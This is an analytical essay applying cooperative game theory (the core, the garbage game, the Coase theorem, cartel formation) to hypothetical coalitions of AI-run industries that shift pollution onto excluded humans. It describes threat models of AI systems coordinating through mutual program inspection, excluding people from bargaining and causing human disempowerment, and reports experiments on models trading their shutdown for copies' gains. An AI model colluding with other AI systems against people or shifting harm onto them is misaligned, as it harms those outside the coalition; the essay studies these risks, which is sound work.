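# Coalitions among AI systems and the harm they shift onto those outside them

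## Coalitions, side effects and the people left outside

In game theory, a coalition is a group of decision-makers who choose their actions jointly and share the result. Oil exporters who agree on a price form one, and so do states that sign a fishing treaty. Because members share their losses, they have good reason to limit the damage they do to each other, but much less reason to limit the damage they do to anybody else. Advanced AI systems may one day form coalitions that exclude people, who depend on things machines can do without, such as clean air and farmland.

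Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, listed in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) the industries that an economy needs in order to build and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. Counting chip-making, robotics and data centres separately brings the total to ten. If AI systems ran all ten and could bargain with one another, what would happen to the billions of people who live among the mines and server halls but have no part in the bargaining?

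Whether an agreement between firms' AI systems helps outsiders depends on the pollutant and the ways of controlling it. Suppose dust from a smelter settles on a power company's solar panels and costs the company 5 a day, and a filter would cost the smelter 3. Without an agreement, the AI that runs the smelter has no reason to buy the filter. With one, the power company pays the smelter 4 to fit it, each firm ends up 1 better off, and people nearby breathe cleaner air. But if the firms could build a taller chimney for 2, which would carry the dust over the panels and into a town, they would choose it because it is cheaper than the filter, and the town would be worse off than without the agreement. A solvent that leaks into the groundwater would cost 1 to contain and does 20 of harm, all to people who drink from wells. Because none of the firms loses anything, the leak continues whether or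 not they cooperate.

### The terms

Game theorists analyse such bargains with a cooperative game, a model that assigns a value to each possible coalition, and then ask which agreements can last. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff it can secure for its members. For three neighbours who could share a taxi home, that payoff is the money they save. If the ride costs £12 however many people are in the car, one neighbour alone saves nothing, any two save £12 between them, and all three save £24.

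The core is the set of ways to divide the joint payoff that no group of players could improve on by breaking away. A fare of £4 each is in the core. If one neighbour instead demands £7 from each of the other two, so that she can pay the driver £12 and keep £2, that division is outside the core, because the other two could travel without her and pay £6 each. Formally, let N be the set of all players and x_i the share that player i receives. The division is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and, for every coalition S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S).

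Some games have an empty core, which means that however the gains are divided, some group could do better by leaving. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives a three-player example in which any two players can claim a prize of 1. To keep any pair from leaving, each pair must receive at least 1. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to share. Three children who divide a cake by majority vote have this problem, and polluters who bargain over where to dump their waste can have it too.

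An externality is an effect of someone's action on others that is not part of the actor's own losses or gains, such as bonfire smoke that drifts onto a neighbour's washing. To internalise a harm is to count it as harm to oneself when deciding, as a farmer does when he buys the farm downstream and starts to care what runs off his fields. A non-member, or outsider, is anyone a coalition affects who has no part in its decisions. If two flatmates agree to move the stereo from the wall between their rooms to the wall they share with a neighbour, the neighbour is an outsider to their agreement. The flatmates have also engaged in harm shifting, which means moving harm from a coalition's members to people outside it.

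The neighbour's lost sleep is not counted in v(S), which adds up only the members' payoffs. Serrano's basic model also assumes that players outside a coalition cannot prevent it from reaching its payoffs. He notes that more general models allow for externalities between coalitions, but leaves them aside. The textbook core can therefore help us judge whether ten AI systems would stick to an agreement, but it leaves out any effect on the town under the chimney.

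A coalition can also include people, such as a human owner who still has a say in what the smelter does. In his 2024 essay, Critch expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that serves machines and to gain power from it for a while, until it replaces them too.

### What machines need and what people need

Machines need cooling, power and metals, but they do not eat or breathe. Chamayou (2026) explains in *Radical Philosophy* that electronic devices slow down and fail more often above certain temperatures, and that if cooling stops altogether, operators have to switch everything off to prevent permanent damage. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, useful minerals and plausibly nuclear fuel. The paper argues that a machine civilisation could in principle grow there because it "does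 not require Earth-like habitability", but puts that project decades to a century away, even with much better robots.

Habitability here means the temperature, air, water and food supply that humans need to survive on Earth. Much of the damage to it could leave machines unharmed. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other until farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a more mundane scenario in which landowners find that solar panels earn more than crops, food supplies dwindle, and in some regions pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also builds up.

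These stories were invented to answer people who ask how such an end could come about. They show that the harm is physically possible, but they give no way to estimate how likely it is. In 2024, Critch put the chance at about 50 per cent that people will gradually cede the Earth to artificial general intelligence and then die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of these. This is a personal forecast, and he offers no model that a reader could check.

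The needs of AI systems and people also overlap, which gives people some protection. A hotter planet makes data centres harder to cool, so a coalition of AI systems would have its own interest in limiting warming. This protection is limited, because conditions that suit machines can still harm people. Air conditioning cools a server hall by pumping heat outdoors, where it affects people nearby, and river water can be cold enough to cool servers but too polluted to drink.

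### Would AI systems find each other cheaper to deal with?

People could end up outside a coalition simply because AI systems coordinate more easily with each other than with people. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai thought it likely that AI systems will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. One way is for two systems to merge by combining their utility functions, the scores by which they rank outcomes, and acting as a single agent. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property. Dai answered that systems that can merge would need no law among themselves, which would weaken that hope.

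Copying is another reason. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can duplicate software easily and spread the cost of training over millions of instances. An instance that identifies another as a near-copy may be able to predict its choice with little or no discussion. Speed is a further reason. In Critch's production web, the automated companies negotiate so fast that they switch to digital currencies rather than wait for human-managed banks. Nobody in the story decides to shut people out, but they are excluded because they are too slow.

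The last reason, mutual inspection, has mathematical support. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player gains by changing only their own action.

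Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program before it moves. CliqueBot, which Tennenholtz described in 2004, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one player swaps in a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player earns 1 at most, so neither player has a reason to swap. Later researchers replaced the text comparison with a proof search, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) recount in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their programs look for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate, and defect if they find none. Two such programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

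CliqueBot shows how a membership test can exclude people without ill will. Someone who plays in person has no source code to show, so CliqueBot always defects against them. They could avoid this by sending a copy of CliqueBot to play for them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that humans, by comparison, can read one another's intentions only in part, through tone of voice and facial expression, and otherwise rely on contracts, treaties and audits, which cost more.

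There are good reasons to doubt that real systems will have these advantages. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent may know little more about another than that both belong to the same model family. They modelled this partial knowledge by giving each program a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency produced more cooperation, so the advantage of machines depends on how much they can see of each other. Even full access to a neural network's weights may not help much, because it is hard to predict the network's behaviour from them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the early program constructions as brittle and adds that players who can simulate each other also gain new ways to threaten each other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent's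 preferences change in the middle of a game, or that people reprogram them, which would make the agent's promises less reliable.

Copies of an AI system may work for rival owners. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish an agent that cares about its group from one that helps a copy because the copy shares its goals. Only the first should keep helping once their interests diverge. Easy cooperation among machines leaves people out only if cooperation with people remains difficult. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent, and people who could communicate cooperated with an AI no less than with a human. The case for expecting easy cooperation is strong for copies that pursue one goal but much weaker for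 systems that different companies train for different ends, and an economy of ten industries could contain either kind.

### Side effects, attacks and crossfire

A group of AI systems could harm people through ordinary production, by attacking them, or by fighting one another with people caught in the middle. Harm is a side effect rather than an attack if the plan would work just as well without it. Solar panels built on farmland generate the same power even if the people who lose their food supply find food elsewhere, whereas a pathogen used as a weapon fails if nobody gets ill. A famine caused by the solar panels is still a side effect if the coalition foresees it and builds them anyway. The distinction doesn't make the famine any less bad for the people who starve, but it matters for the remedy, because a coalition that gains nothing from the harm itself will avoid it as soon as doing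 so takes fewer resources than causing it.

Critch and Tsimerman classify killing first by whether it is intentional, then sort intentional killing by who holds the intent: states, institutions, individuals or an AI. They count war as intentional even if the attackers meant to kill only some of those who die. In their story about states, drone fleets with hard-coded red lines respond to each other's counterattacks until almost nobody is left alive.

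War is better studied separately from the side effects of coalitions, because cooperation affects the two differently. AI systems that made peace with each other would spare the people between them, but they might still leave the smelter's dust where it was or send it to the town. The subject here is side effects, and attack and war are discussed only where they are relevant to them.

Competition can harm outsiders too. In Critch's production web, it drives companies to use up the farmland because those that automate slowly fall behind, and one of his remedies is to ease the pressure to produce. Firms that agree to produce less, as cartels do, may also pollute less. A coalition of AI systems could therefore be better or worse for outsiders than competition among the same systems, depending on what the members agree about.

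### Evidence about systems that do not exist

AI-run industries that bargain without people do not exist yet, so all the evidence about them is indirect. Theorems are the most certain part of it. Duclaux and colleagues verified theirs with Lean, a proof-checking program. Such results hold wherever their assumptions hold, but a proof-checker cannot be used to check whether future AI systems will satisfy those assumptions.

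Human cartels and pollution agreements provide long records of behaviour with real money at stake. But their members breathed the same air as outsiders and answered to courts and voters. If a human coalition spared its neighbours, these constraints may be the whole explanation, and they would not carry over to AI systems. Evidence that human coalitions harmed outsiders transfers more easily, because their members did so despite these constraints.

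In an experiment, Perrault and Wilder put three AI models into an invented economy in which an instance shuts down once its credits fall below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, usually accepted its own shutdown if a copy described as its "continuation" would collect 10,000 extra credits. It almost never did so when the copy was described as its "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner. Behaviour that changes with one word is a poor guide to the next generation of models, and Perrault and Wilder warn that their results may not predict what models do in new settings.

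Some of the evidence comes from systems already in use. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Hammond and colleagues, described most of the dangerous dynamics as not yet present. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for other agents. Such cases are few, and Perrault and Wilder write that it would be difficult to tell from the public evidence whether the agents valued the others' success for its own sake or as a means to something else.

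Arguments about far more capable systems deal directly with the ten industries, but there are no observations to check them against. They are only as good as their premises, such as that AI systems will prefer each other to people as partners, or that they will have no use for breathable air. Researchers can already test some of these premises with the other kinds of evidence.

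## Why bargaining over pollution can have no stable outcome

Ten AI-run industries may be unable to reach any lasting agreement about their waste, let alone one that spares people from it. The best-known model of this problem involves household garbage. *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) introduced it to show that even when players can bargain freely, there may be no deal that lasts.

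### The garbage game

Each of n players has one bag of garbage and must put it in somebody's yard. A yard's owner loses 1 for each bag that lands there, and players can pay each other. Abe (2020), in *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*, restates the rule that a coalition's members dump all their bags on the players outside, who dump all of theirs on the members.

This rule fixes the value of every coalition. If S has |S| members, then n − |S| players are outside it, and each of them delivers one bag. The members have got rid of their own bags, so for any coalition smaller than the whole group

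v(S) = −(n − |S|).

A coalition of all n players has nobody outside it to dump on, so all n bags stay with its members and v(N) = −n. With three players, one player alone loses 2, a pair loses 1 and all three together lose 3.

The core of the three-player game is empty. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the players' shares. Every pair will stay only if x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃ are each at least −1. Adding these conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ −3, so the shares must total at least −1.5. But there are three bags, so the shares total −3, and no division satisfies all three pairs.

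The bargaining would keep cycling from one agreement to another. Suppose everyone agrees to keep their own bag, at a loss of 1 each. Players 1 and 2 can do better by dumping on player 3. They then receive only player 3's bag and lose 0.5 each, while player 3 loses 2. Player 3 can respond by offering to join player 1 in dumping on player 2, with player 1 losing 0.25 and player 3 losing 0.75. Player 2 would then have two bags and a reason to offer one of the others a better deal.

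The shortfall grows with the number of players. Any group of n − 1 players can limit its loss to 1, and satisfying every such group would require a total loss of at most n/(n − 1). For ten players that is about 1.1, but their ten bags cause a total loss of 10. The problem doesn't arise with two players, because each ends up with the other's bag and neither has anyone else to team up with.

The proof is one case of a general test, the Bondareva-Shapley condition, which Olga Bondareva published in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967. Imagine that players split their day among several coalitions. Let λ_S be the fraction of the day for which coalition S operates, and require that every player's day is exactly full, so that for each player i the fractions λ_S of the coalitions that include i add up to 1. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games*, call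 such weights balanced. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every set of balanced weights,

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N).

The test is that no timetable of smaller coalitions may yield a higher total payoff than the whole group gets by staying together all day. In the garbage game, let each of the three pairs operate for half the day. Each player belongs to two pairs, so each player's day is full. The timetable's total payoff is 3 × ½ × (−1) = −1.5. The whole group gets −3, so the game fails the test.

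Tokyo's wards were once in something like this game. In *Garbage Gameと排除費用について* (on the garbage game and the cost of exclusion), Nakayama recounts that most of the city's garbage went to Kōtō ward until the ward rebelled, which set off what people called the garbage war. The governor, Ryokichi Minobe, proposed that each ward dispose of its own garbage. That rule cannot last in Shapley and Shubik's game, because all the wards but one would gain by agreeing to dump their garbage on the one left out.

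Nakayama changed one assumption by letting any coalition S pay a cost C(S) to keep outside garbage out. Since the players outside can do the same, the members must keep their own bags, and with one bag each v(S) = −|S| − C(S). In the three-player game, a pair that breaks away now loses at least 2 instead of 1, which is no better than keeping its own bags under the three-way agreement. No group, whatever its size, does better by breaking away, so the governor's rule is in the core. Nakayama takes Kōtō's revolt as a sign that exclusion was possible in Tokyo too.

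Charging for dumping could have the same result. If a household must pay 1 for every bag it dumps, dumping costs as much as keeping the bag, so the household gains nothing by it. Nakayama credits this observation to a 1973 note by the economist D. A. Starrett. But someone has to watch for dumping and collect the money, and Nakayama argues that setting up such monitoring amounts to making exclusion possible. So bargaining over garbage has a stable outcome if people can refuse the garbage or charge for it.

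### A yard whose owner has no say

The following variant is an illustration, not a published result. Three AI systems play the garbage game next to a fourth yard, owned by a human. She keeps her own garbage, cannot send back what the others throw into her yard, and has no part in the bargaining.

The three AI systems can now put all their bags in an outsider's yard and lose nothing, so v(N) = 0. A pair that breaks away can still receive a bag from the third system, and a single system can receive bags from the other two, so their values stay at −1 and −2. Since no coalition is worth more than 0, no balanced weighting of coalitions can total more than v(N). The game therefore meets the Bondareva-Shapley condition, and its core is no longer empty.

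Every outcome in the core also puts all the garbage on the human's lawn. The three systems' shares must add up to v(N), which is 0. Payments between them cancel out, and they lose 1 for each bag in their own yards, so the total can be 0 only if those yards are clean. The payments can vary from one core outcome to another. The bags do as much damage as before, but v(N) has risen from −3 to 0 because it leaves out her loss. If she could throw bags and make deals, she would be a fourth player in the original game, and the core would be empty again.

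The result is narrower if her yard is harder to reach. Suppose that a system loses c by taking a bag there and nothing by dumping it on another AI system. If c is less than 1, the three systems together still lose least by using her yard, 3c in total. But two of them can leave, dump on the third and lose only 1 between them. If the three share the loss equally, a pair loses 2c under the agreement, so the agreement holds only if c is at most ½. An unequal split can't raise this limit, because each pair must lose no more than 1, which means the three together can lose no more than 1.5. With n systems the limit is 1/(n − 1), which for ten systems is one-ninth of the damage that a bag does. If c is between one-ninth and 1, all ten together would lose least by dumping on the human, but nine of them could lose even less by dumping on the tenth.

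Nakayama's exclusion costs remove that limit. If the AI systems can keep each other's garbage out, a group that leaves can no longer dump on the rest. It would still have to haul its own bags to the human, and it would also have to spend resources defending itself. The agreement to use her yard therefore lasts for any c below 1. Dumping on people is most stable when AI systems can defend themselves against each other but people have no defense against AI systems.

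Abe's work suggests that being weak is enough to make even a player a target. In his version, players cannot pay each other and may start with different amounts of garbage. Suppose three players have 3, 12 and 15 units. If everyone keeps their own, the two larger players can send all 27 of their units to the smallest and risk at most 3 in return, so the arrangement does not last. Abe proves that it is always stable for everyone to dump on the player with the least garbage, who has the least to throw back, which he calls bullying. Stable here means that no group could be sure of making all its members better off by leaving, whatever the other players did.

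This seems to contradict Shapley and Shubik's result, but the two differ in whether players can pay each other. Say that each of three players has one bag, players 2 and 3 dump on player 1, and player 1 dumps on player 2. Player 1 would like to team up with player 2 against player 3. But player 3 might respond by dumping on player 2, who would then be no better off and so has no reason to switch. If payments are possible, players 1 and 2 can agree to dump on player 3 and split the loss from whatever bag arrives. Each then loses 0.5, which is less than before, so the original arrangement is not stable. A victim who can pay and be trusted to pay can buy an ally, but the human in the fourth yard is not part of the bargaining and so cannot make the offer.

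### What a breakaway group expects from the others

A group that is thinking of leaving an agreement has to guess how everyone else will react. In the three-player garbage game the guess hardly matters, because a pair faces only one outsider, who will put a bag in one of their two yards. But when the pollution is smoke that drifts over everybody, the guess can determine whether the core is empty.

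Game theorists have named the main assumptions about how outsiders respond when a group leaves an agreement. In the alpha version of the core, a group counts only on what it can guarantee itself, whatever the outsiders do. In the beta version, it counts on what it can always get if it sees the outsiders' move before choosing its own. *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1997) introduced the gamma version, which assumes that when a group leaves, the others split up and each does what is best for itself.

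The three versions can be compared using a made-up example in which three factories share a valley. A factory saves 3 by going without a filter, and each unfiltered chimney costs every factory 2, including its owner. If all three fit filters, each gets 0. If none does, each gets 3 − 6 = −3. A factory that acts alone skips the filter, since it saves 3 and loses only 2 from its own smoke. Two factories that act together both fit filters, because each unfiltered chimney would save the pair 3 but cost them 4.

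Suppose one factory leaves the three-way agreement. Under the gamma guess, the other two stop cooperating, nobody fits a filter, and the factory that left gets −3. If a pair leaves, the third factory skips its filter and the pair loses a total of 4. Both results are worse than the 0 they get by staying, so the agreement to fit filters is in the core. In this example the alpha and beta guesses give the same numbers, because the worst an outsider can do is go without a filter, which it would do anyway.

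Suppose instead that when one factory leaves, the other two stay together and keep their filters. The one that left saves 3 and suffers 2 from its own chimney, so it ends up with 1. Each factory must therefore receive at least 1 to stay, which makes 3 in total, but there is 0 to share, so the core is empty. Chander and Tulkens point out that Carraro and Siniscalco assumed something similar in 1993 and concluded that only small coalitions can last. Who joins such a coalition also depends on its admission rules.

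Chander and Tulkens thought the alpha guess, that outsiders will pollute as much as possible, was implausible because outsiders may hurt themselves by doing so. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler had used this guess in a 1989 model of acid rain that put no upper bound on outsiders' emissions. A group that feared unlimited retaliation would accept almost anything, so the core contained every efficient outcome, and Mäler decided that the concept was useless.

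For the gamma version, Chander and Tulkens proved that the core is non-empty by constructing an agreement that lies in it. Their players are countries whose emissions mix into one common pool. Let g_j be country j's output, which depends on its emissions, and let π_j be the harm that one more unit of pollution does to country j. All the countries cut emissions to the level that is best for the group. Country i then consumes

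(its output without an agreement) − (π_i / Σ π_j) × (the total output that all countries give up).

If three countries suffer harms of 2, 1 and 1 from each extra unit of pollution, and the cuts cost 8 in lost output, they pay 4, 2 and 2. The proof covers the case where each unit does constant harm. It also holds if the harm per unit does not fall too much as the air gets cleaner, or if all the countries value goods and clean air in the same way.

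The agreement relies on a threat that the remaining factories will split up if one leaves, but they have no reason to carry it out. In the valley, the two factories left behind would get −2 each if they kept cooperating and −3 each if they split up. Chander and Tulkens knew that outsiders might stay together. They noted that a group that leaves would generally be better off in that case, and described their own assumption, that the outsiders split up, as granting the group a certain degree of pessimism.

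The formula also counts only the harm done to countries that take part. People in a town at the end of the valley would benefit from the filters, but only because they breathe the same air as the factories. If going without a filter saved 7 instead of 3, the factories would agree to do without, since each unfiltered chimney does only 6 of harm to the three of them combined. They would do so even if each chimney also did 100 of harm to the town.

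Fan and Wang (2025), in *The w-value*, propose a system of permits and prices for choosing one agreement, because the gamma core can contain many agreements or none. Each polluter faces a net price equal to the harm that one more unit of its pollution does to all the other players, and the taxes collected exactly cover the subsidies paid out. They claim that the result always lies in the gamma core if extra emissions bring diminishing returns and do growing damage. If the proof is right, no group of players would gain by leaving when it expects the remaining players to act separately. But the price still leaves out harm to anyone who is not a player.

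Atay and Trudeau reject the alpha and beta guesses too. They assume that the outsiders act together and do what is best for themselves, without trying to hurt the group that left. The outcome in their model depends on who moves first. One of their examples is a queue for a machine that handles one job per period. With three jobs, if each owner loses 1 for every period until their job is done, the owners lose 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 in total. An owner who goes first loses 1 and one who goes last loses 3. A pair loses 3 if it goes first and 5 if it goes last.

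If every group that leaves expects to go last, a loss of 2 each satisfies everyone, because a pair loses 4 by staying and 5 by leaving. If every group that leaves expects to go first, each pair will refuse to lose more than 3. Since each player is in two of the three pairs, the total loss could then be at most 4.5, but it is 6. So the same queue has a stable division if the groups are pessimistic and none if they are optimistic. Atay and Trudeau prove that pessimistic groups always have a stable division when each player's actions can only narrow the choices open to others.

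That result would apply to a landfill with limited space, where every bag leaves less room for the next, but not to the garbage game. The model behind the result assumes that no player's actions directly affect what another player earns, whereas a bag in the garbage game directly damages the yard where it lands. AI systems that compete for the last of a shared resource may therefore find it easier to reach a stable deal than those that dump waste on each other.

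### Two factories and a laundry

Economists have long disputed whether an empty core matters outside game theory. The Coase theorem, named after Ronald Coase, holds that if bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by an externality will agree on an efficient outcome no matter who has the legal rights at the start. The smelter and the power company that split the gain from a filter are a textbook case. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued that the theorem can fail with three parties.

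Aivazian and Callen's example has two factories, A and B, whose smoke raises the costs of a laundry, C. Coase (1981) set out their figures in his reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core: A Comment*. On its own, A earns $3,000 per period, B $8,000 and C $24,000.

| Who agrees | Joint profit of those who agree | Profit of the firm left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | $35,000 |
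| A and B | $15,000 | C: $24,000 | $39,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | B: $8,000 | $39,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | A: $3,000 | $39,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | – | $40,000 |

The three firms' total profit is highest, at $40,000, if both factories close and the laundry runs alone. If the law makes the factories liable for the smoke, they close and the laundry keeps the whole profit. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) explain in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* that the smoke costs the laundry $16,000 and the two factories together can earn at most $15,000, so they cannot afford to compensate it and stay open.

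If the factories are not liable, the laundry has to pay them to stop polluting, and the core is empty. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must receive at least $15,000, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These add up to $82,000, but this total counts each firm twice, so the three firms together need at least $41,000 and have only $40,000 to divide.

Each pair of firms gains $4,000 over what its members would earn on their own, and all three together gain $5,000. The firms are in nearly the same position as three children dividing a cake by majority vote. In Aivazian and Callen's example, the firms divide $40,000 so that A gets $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. B and C then have $35,250 between them but can make $36,000 without A. If they leave, A is back to earning $3,000 on its own and can tempt one of them away with a better offer. Each new agreement can be broken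 up in the same way.

Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He followed the cycle of two-party deals through six rounds, splitting the gain from each new deal equally, and found that A would earn about $4,333 on average, B $9,333 and C $25,333. Every firm does worse than under the three-way deal, because the two-party deals bring in only $39,000. He argued that firms that foresaw this would prefer to stay with the three-way deal.

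This argument has a gap, because a pair that breaks away is still better off until the next deal. Coase did not insist on the argument and turned to the contracts themselves. In Aivazian and Callen's example, anyone can leave a contract at will, but real contracts usually run for a set time and carry penalties. Suppose A and B must each pay C $10,000 per period if they reopen, and C must pay $20,000 per period to any firm it drops for a two-party deal. If B and C leave together, they make $36,000 and owe A $20,000. If A and B leave together, they make $15,000 and owe C $20,000. No pair gains by leaving, so the agreement is stable.

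Coase also doubted that a world of free bargaining was worth studying in such detail, and compared it to telling the future from the entrails of a goose. But making bargaining costly does not reliably solve the problem. Guzzini and Palestrini describe a 2003 model in which Aivazian and Callen assumed that the cost of a deal rises faster than the number of parties. A three-way deal then loses more to these costs than the competing two-party deals do, so the core is even more likely to be empty. A flat fee for each deal has the opposite effect. In the laundry example, a $2,000 fee would cut each pair's gain to $2,000 and the three-way gain to $3,000, which is just enough to satisfy every pair.

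Guzzini and Palestrini suggest reputation as another remedy. If a firm breaks a deal, others may stop trusting it, which makes its later deals more expensive. When this penalty is large enough, the three-way agreement is stable without a clause in the contract. They add that the firms may never reach that agreement.

Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, thought that Aivazian and Callen had made a logical error. In his reading, the Coase theorem claims only that any stable outcome of free bargaining is efficient. If there are no stable outcomes, the theorem is still true but applies to nothing. He wrote that guaranteeing a stable outcome would generally require stopping individuals and pairs from doing what is best for them unless it also benefits everyone affected. He considered such a rule unrealistic and very hard to enforce legally.

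Vind's point saves the theorem but does not make it more useful to people who live near the factories. Coase's remedy depends on someone who can make the firms pay the penalties. Human firms rely on courts for this. AI systems might manage without courts if they could read each other's programs and commit to a response in advance, as CliqueBot does, or if they could merge into one agent. An empty core would then be a weaker obstacle to cooperation among AI systems than among people, though real systems may lack the transparency this requires.

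A stable agreement would help the neighbours in the laundry example but hurt the human in the fourth yard. When the laundry makes a deal with one factory, the other keeps smoking, and when the two factories make a deal with each other, both do. Only an agreement among all three clears the air, and it does so because smoke costs the laundry money. In the fourth-yard example, the agreement that the AI systems find easiest to keep is the one that dumps their garbage on the human. Making a coalition's agreements more stable does nothing for outsiders if the pollution that reaches them harms none of the coalition's members.

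## Which coalitions form and whom they leave out

The human in the fourth yard would be much safer if the AI systems included her in their bargaining, because they would then count her losses instead of treating her lawn as free space. Economists who study who joins a coalition have mostly looked at firms and countries. Their answers depend first on how the coalition affects those who stay outside it.

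### Who would want to join

In a 1983 paper on price leadership, Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors asked when a cartel can last if every firm is free to join or leave. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining, assuming in both cases that no other firm joins or leaves. For identical firms, let M(s) be what each member earns when the coalition has s members, and O(s) what each outsider earns. The coalition is internally stable if M(s) ≥ O(s − 1) and externally stable if O(s) ≥ M(s + 1).

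A cartel that cuts output to raise the price helps its competitors, who sell at the higher price without cutting their own output. In the simplest textbook model, which has straight-line demand and no costs, each of m independent sellers earns 144/(m + 1)², where 144 just sets the units and a cartel counts as one seller. Three competing firms earn 9 each. If two of them form a cartel, the cartel and the outsider each earn 16, so the cartel's members get 8 apiece. A cartel of all three earns 36, or 12 each, but it isn't internally stable because a firm that left would get 16. The cartel of two isn't internally stable either, because its members would earn 9 each if they went back to competing.

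The cartel's customers are also outsiders, and the cartel leaves them worse off. But the model includes them only as a demand curve, so it doesn't represent whether they would want to join.

Suppose four AI-run firms can form a pool that buys up cheap electricity and leaves less for everyone else. The figures here are made up.

| Firms in the pool | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
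| None | – | 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | – |

The firm outside a pool of three earns 1 and would earn 7 by joining. Once all four are in, none gains by leaving. According to Eyckmans and Finus (2009), the main pattern in the literature is that coalitions that benefit outsiders tend to stay small, while those that harm outsiders tend to grow large. AI systems that shift their waste onto people would harm outsiders, so people would have strong reason to want to join them.

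### What everyone else does

What a firm gains by leaving a cartel depends on how the others respond, as with the three factories in the valley. In the three-firm example, a lone firm earns 9 if the other two compete and 16 if they collude, so no single number describes what it is worth on its own. Game theorists handle this with a partition function, which gives each coalition a value for every way the remaining players might group themselves. It replaces v(S), the value of coalition S, with v(S, P), where P lists who is grouped with whom. *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Vohra and Ray, 1998) defines a bargaining game on such a function and proves that it has an equilibrium.

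A cartel that fails the 1983 test can still hold if its members foresee what would happen after one of them left. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) presents a model in which all players start in one negotiating room. Any group may leave for a room of its own, but it can never return or join players in another room, and everyone predicts what will follow. If one of the three firms leaves, the remaining two earn 8 each as a pair and 9 each if they split, so they split. The firm that left then earns 9 instead of 12, so it would have done better to stay.

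With five firms, foresight no longer holds the full cartel together. Each firm earns 7.2 in the full cartel, but if one leaves, the other four regroup into two pairs. That makes three sellers, and the firm that left earns 9. The pairs hold together because if one broke up, the other would too, and their members would each get 4 instead of 4.5. Ray and Vohra found that a cartel of the whole industry can last with two, three, four or nine firms, but not with five to eight.

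*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) applies similar reasoning to pollution. In its model, n identical regions decide how much pollution to control. Each unit controlled is worth 1 to every region, and in the worked example a region that controls z units pays z²/2. Each member of a coalition of s regions controls s units, because each unit benefits all s members. Coalitions form one at a time, need every member's consent, and cannot change once formed.

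Four regions that all cooperate get 8 each. But if one stays out, the other three still find it worthwhile to cooperate with each other, and the one outside gets 9.5 while they get 5.5 each. So whichever region moves first stays out. Five regions all cooperate, because if one stayed out, the other four would split into one and three. The region that stayed out would then get 10.5, less than the 12.5 each region gets when all five cooperate. All regions also cooperate when there are 8, 13 or 20 of them, but not at the numbers in between.

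For any other number of regions, the largest number on the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 that is smaller than the total gives the size of one coalition. The remaining regions form a single coalition if their number is on the list, and otherwise divide by the same rule. Ten regions therefore form a coalition of eight and a pair. Each member of the pair gets 66 and each of the eight gets 36, whereas full cooperation would give everyone 50. The two coalitions together control 68 units of pollution, compared with 100 if all ten cooperated and 10 if each acted alone. Ray and Vohra prove that some coalition always contains more than half the regions, so cooperation never collapses altogether.

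Two things stop the eight regions from paying the pair to join them. Before any coalition has formed, every region can claim to be the one that will hold out, and nobody can afford to pay them all. Once the pair has committed itself, a payment would make sense, but the model rules out renegotiation, an assumption that Ray and Vohra say matters. Their later survey, *Coalition Formation* (2013), reports that renegotiation can restore full efficiency under some conditions, such as when coalitions do not affect one another, but not in general. AI systems that could renegotiate with almost no effort might therefore get more than eight out of ten members to join, though no theorem guarantees it.

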